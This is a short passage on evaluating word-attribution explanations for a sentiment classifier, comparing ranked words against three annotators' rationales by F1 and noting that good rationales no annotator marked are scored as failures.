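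Matching the length of each annotator's rationale in each text requires a ranking of the words. With the attribution method that ranks "worst" first, "movie" fourth and "seen" fifth, the top one, two and five words have F1 scores of 1, 0.50 and 0.60 against the three annotators. The average is 0.70, compared with 0.13 for the same numbers of random words. The lowest score is against the annotator who marked "worst movie", because the method ranks two other words ahead of "movie".

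The removal tests already put "worst" and the five-word phrase almost level for an imaginary classifier.

A model that marked "left the cinema before it was over" would still fail, even though that is a good rationale. It would score 0 in every column and be in the wrong clause, just like a model that marked "friends". To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people more questions, such as asking the annotators whether those words are also evidence, or asking new readers to guess the label from those words alone.
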